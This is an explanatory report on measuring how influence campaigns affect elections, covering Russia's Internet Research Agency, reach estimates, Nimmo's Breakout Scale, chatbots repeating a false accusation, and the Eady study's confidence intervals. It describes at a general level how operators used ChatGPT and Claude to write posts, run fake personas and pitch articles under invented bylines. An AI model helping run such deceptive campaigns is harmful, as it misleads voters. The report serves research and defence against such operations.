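# Measuring the Real and the Perceived Effect of Automated Influence Campaigns on Elections

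## What influence campaigns are and what affecting an election means

An influence campaign is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what a public thinks or does, using fake or paid accounts, websites or people. Parties and hired groups run such campaigns at home, and governments run them against foreign electorates. According to a post on a University at Buffalo site, Beijing paid for such work in the Philippines to spread pro-China narratives. Campaigns have other targets too, but people most often ask whether one worked when it targets an election, because an election ends in a count.

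Much of the activity in influence campaigns comes from troll accounts and bots. A troll account is run by someone paid to pose as an ordinary user, and a troll farm is an office full of such people. A bot is an account whose posts are produced by software. Many campaigns use both. *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* (Swed and Giemza, 2025) describes hundreds of workers in St Petersburg who ran bots and fake accounts to influence the 2016 US presidential election. This mixture complicates measurement, because a bot that repeats one slogan ten thousand times adds ten thousand posts to the total but may not increase the number of people who see the slogan.

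Attribution means identifying who is behind an account or a campaign, with a stated degree of confidence. Outsiders depend heavily on the platforms for it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) is the most detailed official account of Russian activity on social media that year. It relied largely on the platforms to identify the Russian accounts, and it warned that neither the platforms nor the government knew the full scope of the activity. Any figure for the size of a campaign therefore covers only the part that has been found.

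### The Internet Research Agency

The standard case in this field is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts before and after the 2016 election. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to President Putin and the head of the Wagner mercenary group, funded and directed it. Putin denied any knowledge of the operation, but the Senate Intelligence Committee judged his denial false. Attribution is seldom as firm as it is in this case. In February 2023 Prigozhin went further than prosecutors had, saying in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Russia's Prigozhin admits links to what U.S. says was election-meddling troll farm* (2023) that he had thought up the agency, created it and managed it for a long time.

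The Justice Department's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes the organisation. By April 2014 the IRA had set up a department focused on the American public, sometimes called the "translator project", which had more than eighty employees by July 2016. Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and received lists of US holidays, so that the timing and topics of their fake American accounts' posts would be plausible. One former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, described a quota for each shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on other trolls' posts.

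They worked on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, mostly with free posts. Advertising, which drew most of the early press attention, cost about $100,000 over two years. The wider project, which included the American work, had a budget of about $1.25 million a month. Most of the posts did not mention the election. Researchers who analysed the data for the Senate Intelligence Committee found Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton named in roughly 6 percent of the tweets, 7 percent of the Facebook posts and 18 percent of the Instagram posts. The other posts built an audience and gave the accounts a character. A Facebook page called "Army of Jesus" published devotional messages for days, posted a false story about Clinton and the Pledge of Allegiance on November 1, 2016, and returned to devotional messages the next day.

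The evidence suggests that the IRA's campaign had two aims. The first was to help Trump and hurt Clinton. IRA managers told staff to criticise Clinton at any opportunity and to spare Trump and Bernie Sanders, her rival for the Democratic nomination, and accounts aimed at Black Americans urged them to stay at home or vote for a third candidate. The second was to spread discord in general. Prosecutors quote a stated goal, dating from 2014, of spreading distrust towards the candidates and the political system, and after the election the IRA organised rallies in New York both for and against the president-elect. Prigozhin said he had built the agency to protect Russia from Western propaganda. Anyone who measures the campaign's effect has to decide which aim to test, because a drop in Black turnout would show up in the election result, whereas an increase in hostility between Americans might not.

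The IRA was also only one part of Russia's election interference that year. Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations* lists two others, a hacking operation by Russian military intelligence and an effort to infiltrate the Trump campaign. An estimate of the effect of IRA posts leaves out any effect of the stolen emails.

### What generative AI changes

Savchuk's quota is a useful benchmark because nearly everything in it is short text, which a language model writes in seconds for almost nothing. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that AI gives foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages. Images and video have also become cheap to make. During the 2024 US campaign, Russia used AI to create false text, photos, video and audio, and Iran used it for fake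 posts and news articles, according to GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election*.

Language used to be a barrier too. The IRA tested recruits for its Facebook department on their English and grasp of American politics, and it paid them double. A language model supplies both skills. Two Six Technologies, which builds tools to identify influence accounts, found in *More Sophistication, Less Slop* that Russian and Chinese operators use AI to translate and illustrate posts, and that their accounts now behave more like humans instead of flooding the platforms with filler.

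Conversation may matter more than any of this. Older bots could repeat a slogan or repost a message, but a persona run by a language model can answer any number of strangers in character and keep each exchange going. Such an account counts as a bot because software produces its posts, but to the people it talks to, it looks like a troll account or an ordinary user. It also lets a handful of people do work that took the IRA a building full of staff. In Ghana's 2024 election, investigators uncovered 171 fake accounts, produced with ChatGPT, that promoted one party and smeared the opposition leader. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, adds planning to the list of uses, though her sources were not sure in October 2026 that anyone was yet applying those methods to that year's midterms.

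AI systems can also spread a campaign's material to people who never see the original post. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-made video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected it to a Russia-linked group called Storm-1516. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Exposure therefore means that a campaign's content appeared in a person's feed or in a chatbot's answer to them, whether or not they read it.

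Outside researchers have a harder time showing how far campaigns have changed. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared tweets from one presidential debate night in 2016 with tweets from another in 2024. Within clusters of tweets on the same subject, the average overlap in wording fell from 0.99 (where 1 means identical words) to 0.27, and original posts rose from 59 to 93 percent of tweets. They consider these changes consistent with AI-written campaigns. But the 2016 tweets came from accounts attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency, while the 2024 tweets came from a general collection about the election and were not attributed to anyone. The contrast would be much the same if ordinary people had written the 2024 tweets to express their own opinions.

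Writing may also never have been the main expense. The best-paid English-language trolls earned roughly $1,000 a month in 2015. Even at double that wage, eighty of them would have cost $160,000 a month, about 13% of a $1.25 million monthly budget that also covered operations inside Russia and in other countries. Collecting followers took the IRA years, and cheap text helps with that only indirectly.

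### Four quantities

Arguments about whether a campaign "worked" tend to slide between four different numbers.

The number of posts a campaign made is the easiest measure to find and the least informative. The Senate Intelligence Committee gives the Internet Research Agency's (IRA's) output on Twitter as 10.4 million tweets in one place and nearly 8.5 million in another. Only 36 percent were in English, which leaves about three million that most American voters could have read. The accounts were also more active after the election than before it.

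A campaign's reach is the number of different people exposed to it at least once. Facebook estimated that the IRA reached up to 126 million Americans over more than two years. Some of what a campaign posts may reach no one, and about a quarter of the IRA's advertisements were never shown to anyone.

The vote effect is the difference between the election result and what the result would have been without the campaign. None of the figures above measures it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found no meaningful link between exposure and voting. According to the Justice Department's press release on the charges, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies for Scheme*, the indictment contains no allegation that the conduct altered the election's outcome.

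The perceived effect is how much people think a campaign changed votes or opinions. It can be very large even when the campaign changed no votes, and operators are as prone as anyone to overestimating their effect. One IRA employee wrote of opening a small bottle of champagne on the morning after the election, when "the most important result of our work arrived". Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, told the Senate in March 2017 that Russia had run the most effective influence campaign in world history. Neither had measured the campaign's effect on votes. The IRA's managers tracked comments, likes, reposts and audience size, which measure attention.

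### Why a vote effect needs a counterfactual

Suppose a country has one million voters and two candidates, Adams and Baker. Adams polls at 48 percent in the spring. A foreign agency then creates a network of fake accounts that praise Adams, and their posts reach 50,000 voters. Adams wins in the autumn with 51 percent, and commentators credit the fake accounts with the three-point rise.

Over the same months, Baker was caught up in a scandal and prices fell, so Adams might have gained support without the fake accounts. The actual result should be compared with the result in the same country, with the same scandal and prices but no fake accounts. Nobody ever observes this second result, which is called the counterfactual. If Adams would have won 50.9 percent without the fake accounts, the vote effect is 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 votes, and Adams would still have won.

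Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50 to 51 percent is one percentage point but a 2 percent increase in votes, so a writer who mistakes the 2 percent for two points doubles the effect. Vote share and margin also differ. A voter who switches from Baker to Adams takes one vote from Baker and adds one to Adams, so 1,000 switchers change the margin by 2,000 votes. An estimate that does not specify whether it refers to share or margin is of little use in a close race.

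Nobody can rerun the election, so researchers use people who did not see the posts to estimate how the vote would have gone without the posts. For example, they might find 1,000 voters who saw the posts and 1,000 who, by chance, did not, and learn that 52 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second voted for Adams. The best estimate is then that the posts added two percentage points to Adams's share among those who saw them. Those voters made up 5 percent of the electorate, so the estimated effect on the overall result is 5 percent of two points, or the 0.1 points given above.

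But two samples of 1,000 would often differ by a point or two through luck alone. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of effect sizes that are plausible given a study's data. Researchers usually use a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Here the interval runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points among the people exposed. It includes zero, so the posts may have had no effect, but it also includes six points, so the study doesn't prove that they were harmless.

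That example depends on exposure being decided purely by chance. In 2016, exposure to the IRA's tweets was not random. Eady and colleagues found that strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed users would therefore count votes that Trump already had as an effect of the tweets.

### Other ways to do harm

An influence campaign can change votes by getting people to switch candidates, vote for a third candidate or stay home. It can also do damage without changing any votes.

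Influence campaigns can change what the news covers. In May 2016 IRA staff spent $200 to use one Facebook page to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and a second page to call a counter-protest there at the same time. Local news agencies covered the confrontation live, so the dispute reached people who had never seen either page. Journalists can also spread a campaign's material unknowingly. Brandt describes a false persona that placed articles on several genuine alternative news sites in 2016, and American freelancers who did not know that Russia had recruited them in 2020.

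A campaign can also lower trust in the result, which was close to the IRA's stated goal. The relevant measure is then how many citizens believe the count, and a campaign may reduce that number even if it did not affect the vote. The Senate Intelligence Committee cautioned that fear of such operations can damage a society whether or not the foreign capability exists.

Finally, a campaign can give politicians an excuse. A losing candidate can blame foreign accounts and reject the count, and a politician caught on a real recording can call it an AI fake (a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend). Governments can also use the threat as an excuse. A report commissioned by the French government in 2018 and cited by the committee describes an indirect aim of disinformation, which is to provoke governments into measures that violate their own liberal values. A plausible accusation is enough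 for any of these purposes, even if nobody ever finds the accounts.

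## Counting the people a campaign reached

An estimate of a campaign's effect on votes starts from the number of people exposed to it, like the 50,000 voters in Adams and Baker's example. To get that number, an investigator has to find the campaign's accounts, collect their posts, count how often the posts were shown, and work out how many different people they were shown to. The investigator then compares the campaign's posts with the other political posts those people saw, because ten campaign posts matter more to someone who sees twenty political posts a month than to someone who sees four thousand.

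### Finding the accounts

Most published counts start from a list of accounts that a platform has released. Platform staff see evidence that outsiders do not, such as the internet address an account logs in from. In August 2019 Twitter published data on 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese government. According to a Carnegie Endowment handbook for investigators (2022), Twitter made this link partly because some of the accounts had connected from unblocked addresses in mainland China, where the government bars the public from Twitter.

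Outsiders have to take such a list on trust. Twitter has not explained in detail how it identified the IRA accounts, and Eady and colleagues, whose study depends on Twitter's list, could not check it. Lists also leave accounts out. In June 2020 Twitter released another 23,750 accounts linked to the Chinese government but held back 150,000 hacked or stolen ones from the same campaign to protect the original owners' privacy.

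Investigators without a platform's records look for accounts that signed up together, post the same text, retweet one another or post at the same hours. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that the 940 accounts gave locations all over the world but posted during Beijing's working day. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support before switching to posts in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Such patterns are good evidence that accounts work together but weaker evidence of who runs them. Identical wording is weaker evidence still. Three members of Twitter's integrity team warn in the Carnegie Endowment handbook that once genuine activists copy a campaign's text, it becomes very hard to tell the campaign from sincere opinion. An investigator who counts every matching post may therefore count ordinary citizens as part of the campaign, which is itself harmful.

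Internal files leaked by whistleblowers or seized by prosecutors can tie accounts to named people and budgets, as the IRA indictment did. The Australian institute's researchers became highly confident that the Chinese state was behind one set of YouTube channels only after they found tender documents linking the company that ran the channels to the government of Xinjiang. But an operator can also plant a leak. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums. Genuine files can also overstate how many people a campaign reached, because staff have good reason to exaggerate to whoever pays them.

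AI companies now have another kind of evidence, the text that operators typed into their models. OpenAI can see a propagandist's draft before anyone posts it, but it still has to find the finished post on some platform, and it can't see what the same campaign wrote with another company's model.

Because these methods differ in certainty, an investigator can report reach twice, first for the accounts firmly attributed to the campaign and then for a wider set that adds accounts that only behave like them. The difference between the two totals shows how much of the larger one depends on uncertain attribution.

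### From posts to people

People often confuse four terms for audience size. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen. A view is much the same, although each platform sets its own rule for when a video counts as viewed. An interaction is something a user does to a post, such as liking, sharing or answering it. Reach is the number of different people who see the post. If three friends each scroll past a post four times and one of them likes it, the post has twelve impressions, one interaction and a reach of three.

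Researchers outside the platforms can seldom see which posts a user was shown, so they count the posts that could have appeared. Eady and colleagues listed every account their 1,496 respondents followed on Twitter and collected all the tweets those accounts sent in the eight months before the 2016 election. They counted each Russian tweet in that collection as an exposure. The collection held 1.2 billion tweets, or about 3,500 per respondent per day. Hardly anyone scrolls through that many, so respondents probably never saw many of the tweets counted as exposures, and a count of this kind works best as an upper limit on what people saw.

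Follower numbers are a poor substitute, because most of the exposures in the same data came through ordinary accounts that retweeted the Russian trolls. By election day these retweets made up 75 to 80 percent of the total. Adding up the trolls' own followers would have missed most of the audience.

Public counts can also be too high. Campaigns buy likes, follows and shares from a changing set of vendors around the world, partly to make a post look popular and partly to raise it in a platform's rankings. Bots inflate the counts further. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, found a cluster of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures that spread a video for Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network. The accounts retweeted one another and nobody else retweeted them, but their retweets would still have appeared in the video's totals.

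A campaign's audience figures sometimes don't fit together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation named Stop News, one of whose YouTube channels had about 255,000 views on 50 videos. The operation's main X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them. People outside the platform can't tell whether the views came from casual viewers, paid promotion or software, because the public count looks the same in each case.

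Surveys avoid this problem because they start with a known group of people. Eady and colleagues knew their 1,496 respondents were real, so bots could increase the number of tweets each respondent received but not the number of respondents.

The reach of private messages is harder to count. In the Carnegie Endowment handbook, Brazilian data analyst João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos calculates that if all 256 members of a full WhatsApp group each forwarded a message to a different full group, it could reach about 65,500 people, and one more round would take it to 16.7 million. This assumes that everyone forwards the message and nobody belongs to more than one of the groups. Researchers at Rio de Janeiro State University tracked a message falsely claiming that Brazil's electoral court was nullifying votes and found it in ninety groups, which could have held at most 23,040 people at 256 members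 each. The message also appeared on Facebook and may have spread through other groups that the researchers could not see.

### The 2016 figures

After congressional hearings, Facebook reported that 126 million people could have seen the IRA's content over two years. Twitter reported 288 million views between September 1 and November 15, 2016.

The Twitter figure of 288 million views is larger than the whole adult population of the United States, which was about 245 million that year, so it cannot be a count of American voters. We can learn little about reach from it unless we know how many times the average viewer saw a Russian tweet. At nine views each, the total would come from 32 million people, and at ninety views each, from 3.2 million. The total is probably too low, because Twitter later added accounts to its list of Russian trolls without updating it.

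Twitter released a third figure, 1.4 million direct interactions with the tweets. Eady and colleagues treat it as an extreme lower bound on the number of people exposed, because the vast majority of users see posts without liking, retweeting or answering them. The range between the two Twitter figures, 1.4 million to 288 million, is too wide to be useful.

Eady and colleagues used a rough calculation to narrow the estimate of how many people the campaign reached. The Pew Research Center had estimated that 21 percent of Americans used Twitter in 2016, which is about 51 million of 244.8 million adults. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents had at least one tweet from a Russian account in their timelines during the eight months before the election. Applying that share to the 51 million users gives about 32 million people.

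Each input to the 32 million estimate could be off. With 1,496 respondents, sampling error alone could shift the 63 percent by about two and a half points either way, which changes the total by a little over a million people. An error of two points in Pew's 21 percent would change the total by about three million. A larger error could come from the sample, if people who let researchers look at their Twitter accounts follow more political accounts than the average user does. The 32 million also includes people who had only one Russian tweet in their timeline in eight months, even if they never scrolled far enough to see it.

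The Facebook count of 126 million is about four times the Twitter count of 32 million, but this doesn't show that Facebook mattered four times as much, because about 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook. That makes roughly 180 million Facebook users, and 126 million is 70 percent of them, close to the 63 percent on Twitter. These percentages are only loosely comparable, because the Facebook count covers a period three times as long, which gave people more time to come across at least one post. The two counts also can't be added to get 158 million people, since many people used both platforms.

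In the last month of the campaign, when the IRA was most active, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 tweets a day from Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The Russian tweets were therefore just under 3 percent of the tweets from these three sources. The typical user received fewer Russian tweets than this average, because a few users accounted for most of the exposure, and the median user's timeline contained none.

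### The Breakout Scale

A survey linked to people's timelines takes years to produce, but investigators who discover a campaign mid-election have to decide within days how seriously to take it. Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for them. Brookings' summary of his 2020 paper, *The Breakout Scale*, describes it as a way to compare campaigns in real time using only data that anyone can check. The scale has six categories, modelled on the system for tropical storms, and a campaign's category depends on how many platforms and communities its content has spread to. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and the public statements of celebrities as well as social media.

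| Category | How far the content has travelled | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | IRA memes for Black Lives Matter supporters, gun-rights supporters and others, all on Instagram, in October 2019 |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing it on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela began to pick up its posts |
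| Four | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from IRA trolls |
| Five | Repetition by a celebrity or a politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | A real effect on events, law or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that a covert Indian operation had staged |

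Nimmo explains in the Carnegie Endowment handbook that the scale indicates only potential impact, because a campaign that no audience sees has failed, but reaching an audience does not guarantee an effect. The scale also helps investigators decide what to do. They might keep watching a Category One or Two campaign until they are sure who is behind it. With a Category Three campaign, Nimmo suggests telling the platforms first and the public later, because press coverage could lift it to Category Four.

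The categories in Nimmo's Breakout Scale do not measure audience size. A partisan Facebook page with many thousands of followers stays in Category One if nobody outside its circle shares its posts. One Spamouflage video reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers, regardless of how many of them watched it. Nimmo recommends rating separate moments in a long campaign, and he describes both Spamouflage and Secondary Infektion as Category Two operations that occasionally rose to Category Five.

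Category Six needs the most care because it is the only category that refers to consequences. Nimmo places the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 there because it followed a sustained false story about election fraud, but the rating does not measure how many of the rioters would have come without the story. Under the 2020 definition, a call for violence was enough to put a campaign in Category Six. By 2022, Nimmo required a specific threat and an apparent ability to carry it out, so older and newer Category Six ratings may not be comparable.

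OpenAI uses the scale in its reports on campaigns that misuse ChatGPT, and has mostly given low ratings. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), accounts posing as Latinos praised Iran's military strength on X. Typical posts had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. A campaign in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for household electricity bills. OpenAI traced it to China and also rated it Category One, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reported. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found more broadly that campaigns run with AI still reach few real users, judging by engagement.

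Category Three ratings show how much the scale depends on judgement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) gave that rating to Stop News, mainly because real organisations had apparently signed up as its "information partners". A year later the operation's main X account had only 172 followers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes another campaign, which OpenAI placed at the low end of Category Three. That campaign promoted an institute called IBI, which publishes an index of national sovereignty favourable to Russia, and most of its posts received few views. Both campaigns got a middling rating because some outsiders had repeated their material, although it may have reached very few people.

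More basically, the scale underrates campaigns that do not try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* starts from a case that Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a commercial service used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake personas that promoted clients' political messages. The personas tried to build relationships and join communities. A campaign whose AI persona spends months in friendly conversation with two hundred people in one online group is in Category One, even if it has had far more of their attention than any meme. A better count for such campaigns would include the number of people in conversation, the number of exchanges and the length of each relationship. The company whose model wrote the messages is often in the best position to supply those numbers.

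### Articles under invented names

Iranian operators also used a method that the usual counts don't capture. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, calls the operation "Bogus Bylines". According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under those names about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, in about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized publications on international affairs, but one had almost 2 million followers on Facebook.

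Neither of the large numbers in this case measures reach. The count of nearly 100 articles includes some that one outlet republished from another, so the operators placed fewer separate pieces. The 2 million are people who follow an outlet on Facebook, and an unknown fraction of them saw any of these articles. Measuring reach would require the readership of each article, which the outlets have, but OpenAI did not name the outlets. On the Breakout Scale, a campaign comes close to Category Four when an editor accepts a fake byline, because its work then appears in real media under the outlet's own name. However, Nimmo had mainstream media in mind, and most of these publications were not mainstream. The same operators produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. Someone who measured only the comments would have concluded that the campaign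 reached almost nobody.

The Russian campaign in the same report also raises the question of what to count as campaign content. Its operators set up a fake research centre on India's relations with Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own honest research. This research helped the operators by giving the centre a good name, but counting its readers in the campaign's reach would group them with people who saw the operators' forged documents and audio. Some of the forgeries spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. A denial shows that a claim reached someone important, and it also spreads the claim to people who had not heard it.

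### Answers from chatbots

A chatbot's answer has no public view counter. It appears to one person, may differ for the next person who asks, and leaves no copy that a researcher can collect. Researchers therefore need a separate method to measure exposure through chatbots.

False claims get into chatbot answers most easily when little else has been written about the subject, a gap that researchers call a data void. Suppose a fake video accuses a candidate of a crime. In the first hours, while reporters are still checking the claim, the only pages about it are the ones that make the accusation. If a user asks a chatbot about it, the chatbot searches the web and summarises those pages. The false Talarico video got into chatbot answers within a day. Jessica Brandt notes for the Council on Foreign Relations that search engines had the same weakness in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin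 propaganda on topics with little authoritative coverage.

Some researchers suspect that Russia floods the web with text so that chatbots will absorb it. Alyukov and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study for the Harvard Misinformation Review by asking several popular chatbots about Kremlin claims. The chatbots occasionally cited Kremlin-linked sites, but gaps in reliable coverage seemed to explain this better than deliberate manipulation did. The test was small, and the chatbots have changed since. Brandt similarly suggests that the group behind the Talarico video may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. If gaps are the main cause, most exposure should happen in the first hours after a claim appears and on obscure subjects, and an audit that begins a week later will find little.

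The number of people exposed is then the number who ask chatbots about the election, multiplied by the share who ask about this particular claim while the gap is open and by the share of answers that repeat it. Pew found in October 2026 that 8 percent of US adults, about 21 million people, had used a chatbot for information on that year's election. Many of them will have asked about polling hours or ballot measures. If, to use made-up figures, 1 percent asked about a given accusation on the day it spread and a third of the answers repeated it, about 70,000 people would have received the false claim. AI companies could work out the real share of people asking from their records, and outsiders can estimate the share of false answers by putting the same question to each chatbot many times, hour by hour, from the moment the claim appears.

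## Testing whether exposure moved votes: the studies of Russia's troll accounts

Researchers can't tell whether a campaign influenced voters just from the number of people it reached. They also need to know which voters had the posts in their feeds and how those voters' preferences changed during the election. Two teams have done something similar for the IRA's Twitter accounts, one for the 2016 campaign and one for a month in late 2017. Neither found an effect, so it is important to know how large an effect each could have missed.

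### Matching a survey to Twitter feeds

The best test would be to show the trolls' posts to a random group of voters and compare that group with other voters. That would have been unethical, and in 2016 it was also impossible because researchers did not yet know about the trolls. Eady and colleagues could study that election only by luck. Joshua Tucker, a New York University political scientist and a co-author of the study, explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that his research centre already had a survey running that year and that its respondents had agreed to share their Twitter names.

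The polling firm YouGov questioned the 1,496 respondents in April 2016 and again at the end of October, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. In April the parties had not yet chosen their nominees, so respondents ranked the candidates still in the race, and the researchers noted whether each person put Clinton or Trump higher. They scored a change from preferring Clinton in April to voting for Trump as +1, the reverse as −1, and no change as 0.

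Scoring the change in each respondent's preference can account for the concentration of Russian tweets among strong Republicans. A strong Republican who preferred Trump in April and voted for him in November adds nothing to the estimate.

The researchers next used a regression, a method for finding how one quantity tends to vary with another, to see whether people with more Russian tweets in their timelines had higher scores. They measured exposure both as a yes or no and as the logarithm of the number of tweets. The logarithm compresses the differences among heavy users, so going from no tweets to ten counts about as much as going from ten to 120. They then used the fitted regression to predict each person's change twice, once with the Russian tweets actually in that person's timeline and once with none. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions.

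| Outcome | What counts as a move in Trump's favour | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Preferred Clinton in April, voted for Trump | −0.18 |
| Vote, broadly defined | Preferred Clinton in April, then voted for Trump or a third candidate, or did not vote | −0.4 |
| Ranking | Preferred Clinton in April, ranked Trump higher in late October | −0.4 |

All three estimates are slightly negative, meaning exposure was associated with a shift away from Trump, but none is distinguishable from zero. The 90 percent confidence interval for the vote itself runs from −1.15 to +0.78 points.

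The broad definition matters because a Clinton supporter who followed the IRA's advice to stay home or vote for a third candidate would not show up in the first row.

### Fifteen people

One percent of the respondents, about fifteen people, accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian tweets, and the top tenth accounted for 98 percent. Exposure to other political content was less concentrated, with the top 1 percent accounting for 24 percent of exposures to news media and 37 percent of exposures to politicians.

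Respondents' timelines held about 680,000 Russian tweets over eight months. By a rough calculation from the study's totals, the fifteen heaviest recipients averaged around 140 a day each, while the least exposed nine-tenths of the sample averaged about ten each in the whole period. Almost no respondents therefore received close to the average of 4 Russian tweets a day in the last month.

The estimates depend largely on the heavily exposed people, as Eady and colleagues acknowledge, and most of them were strong Republicans. Someone who already preferred Trump in April could score 0 or −1 but never +1, so even if the tweets did nothing, these respondents would tend to pull the estimate below zero. The researchers also fitted a model that adjusts for April preference, and its results were much the same, which reduces this concern. But the sample still had too few heavily exposed people who could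 have shifted towards Trump, and no adjustment can make up for that.

Tucker and his colleagues argue that if the people who received nearly all the tweets were already Trump voters, the tweets could have won him few votes. This argument doesn't depend on the regression, and it's probably the strongest reason to doubt that the Twitter campaign mattered much.

### Ruling out large effects

A study can fail to find an effect because none exists or because the study is too small to detect one. An ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish between these, because it only measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were zero. When a study is small and its data are noisy, almost no result would be surprising under that assumption.

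In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a bound, supposes that the true effect is at least that large, and asks whether the data would be surprising in that case. Eady and colleagues used two one-sided tests, one for an effect at or above the upper bound and one for an effect at or below the lower bound. If the researcher can reject both possibilities at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the effect lies between the bounds. Checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls inside the bounds gives the same answer, because the interval leaves out 5 percent at each end.

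For attitudes, the researchers tested whether they could rule out a relationship with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread. If people's changes on a 100-point question had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, 0.2 standard deviations would be five points. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and tariffs on China, and placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. They also placed the two candidates on the same nine scales, which shows how far apart they thought the candidates were. The researchers could rule out a relationship of that size for 17 of the 18 outcomes. The estimates were around 0.05 standard deviations.

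Whether that is reassuring depends on how large a realistic effect would be. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which professionally made, targeted advertisements on immigration and LGBTQ issues moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. Russian tweets could have been ten times as persuasive as those advertisements and still fallen within the bound. The test rules out the dramatic change in opinion that some public accounts of 2016 implied, but it can't rule out an effect of the size political persuasion usually has.

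The ends of the interval around the vote estimate are the largest effects in each direction that the data fail to reject. The data reject a gain for Trump of more than 0.78 points and a loss of more than 1.15. Elsewhere, the published paper gives the gain as less than 0.7 points in 95 percent of simulations, which should be the same figure as the 0.78. The discrepancy matters because the researchers compare the bound with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points and so falls between the two figures.

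Some accounts of the study claimed much more than its confidence intervals support. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics announced in *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated* that the online push "didn't change attitudes or voting behavior". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the commentator Glenn Greenwald used the study to dismiss the whole subject of Russian interference as a conspiracy theory. Tucker rejected that reading in his interview with Hendrix, since the study assumes that Russia interfered and measures only the effect of one part of the interference.

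### From Twitter users to the electorate

Wisconsin is the right state for judging whether a campaign could have decided the election. Clinton needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the Electoral College, so a decisive campaign must have shifted the margin by at least as much as Trump's lead in Wisconsin, the widest of the three. Eady and colleagues call Wisconsin Trump's closest win, but Michigan (0.23 points) and Pennsylvania (0.72) were closer.

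The bound counts people who switched from Clinton to Trump, though, and each switch changes the margin between them by two votes. The equivalent bound on the margin is therefore about 1.56 points, twice Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin. The study doesn't rule out an effect among Twitter users large enough to have decided the state.

But only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter. If the tweets affected only those users, a shift of 0.78 points among them becomes 0.21 × 0.78, or about 0.16 points, in the whole electorate, which moves the margin by about 0.33 points. Removing an effect of that size would have given Clinton Michigan but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Trump would still have won the presidency.

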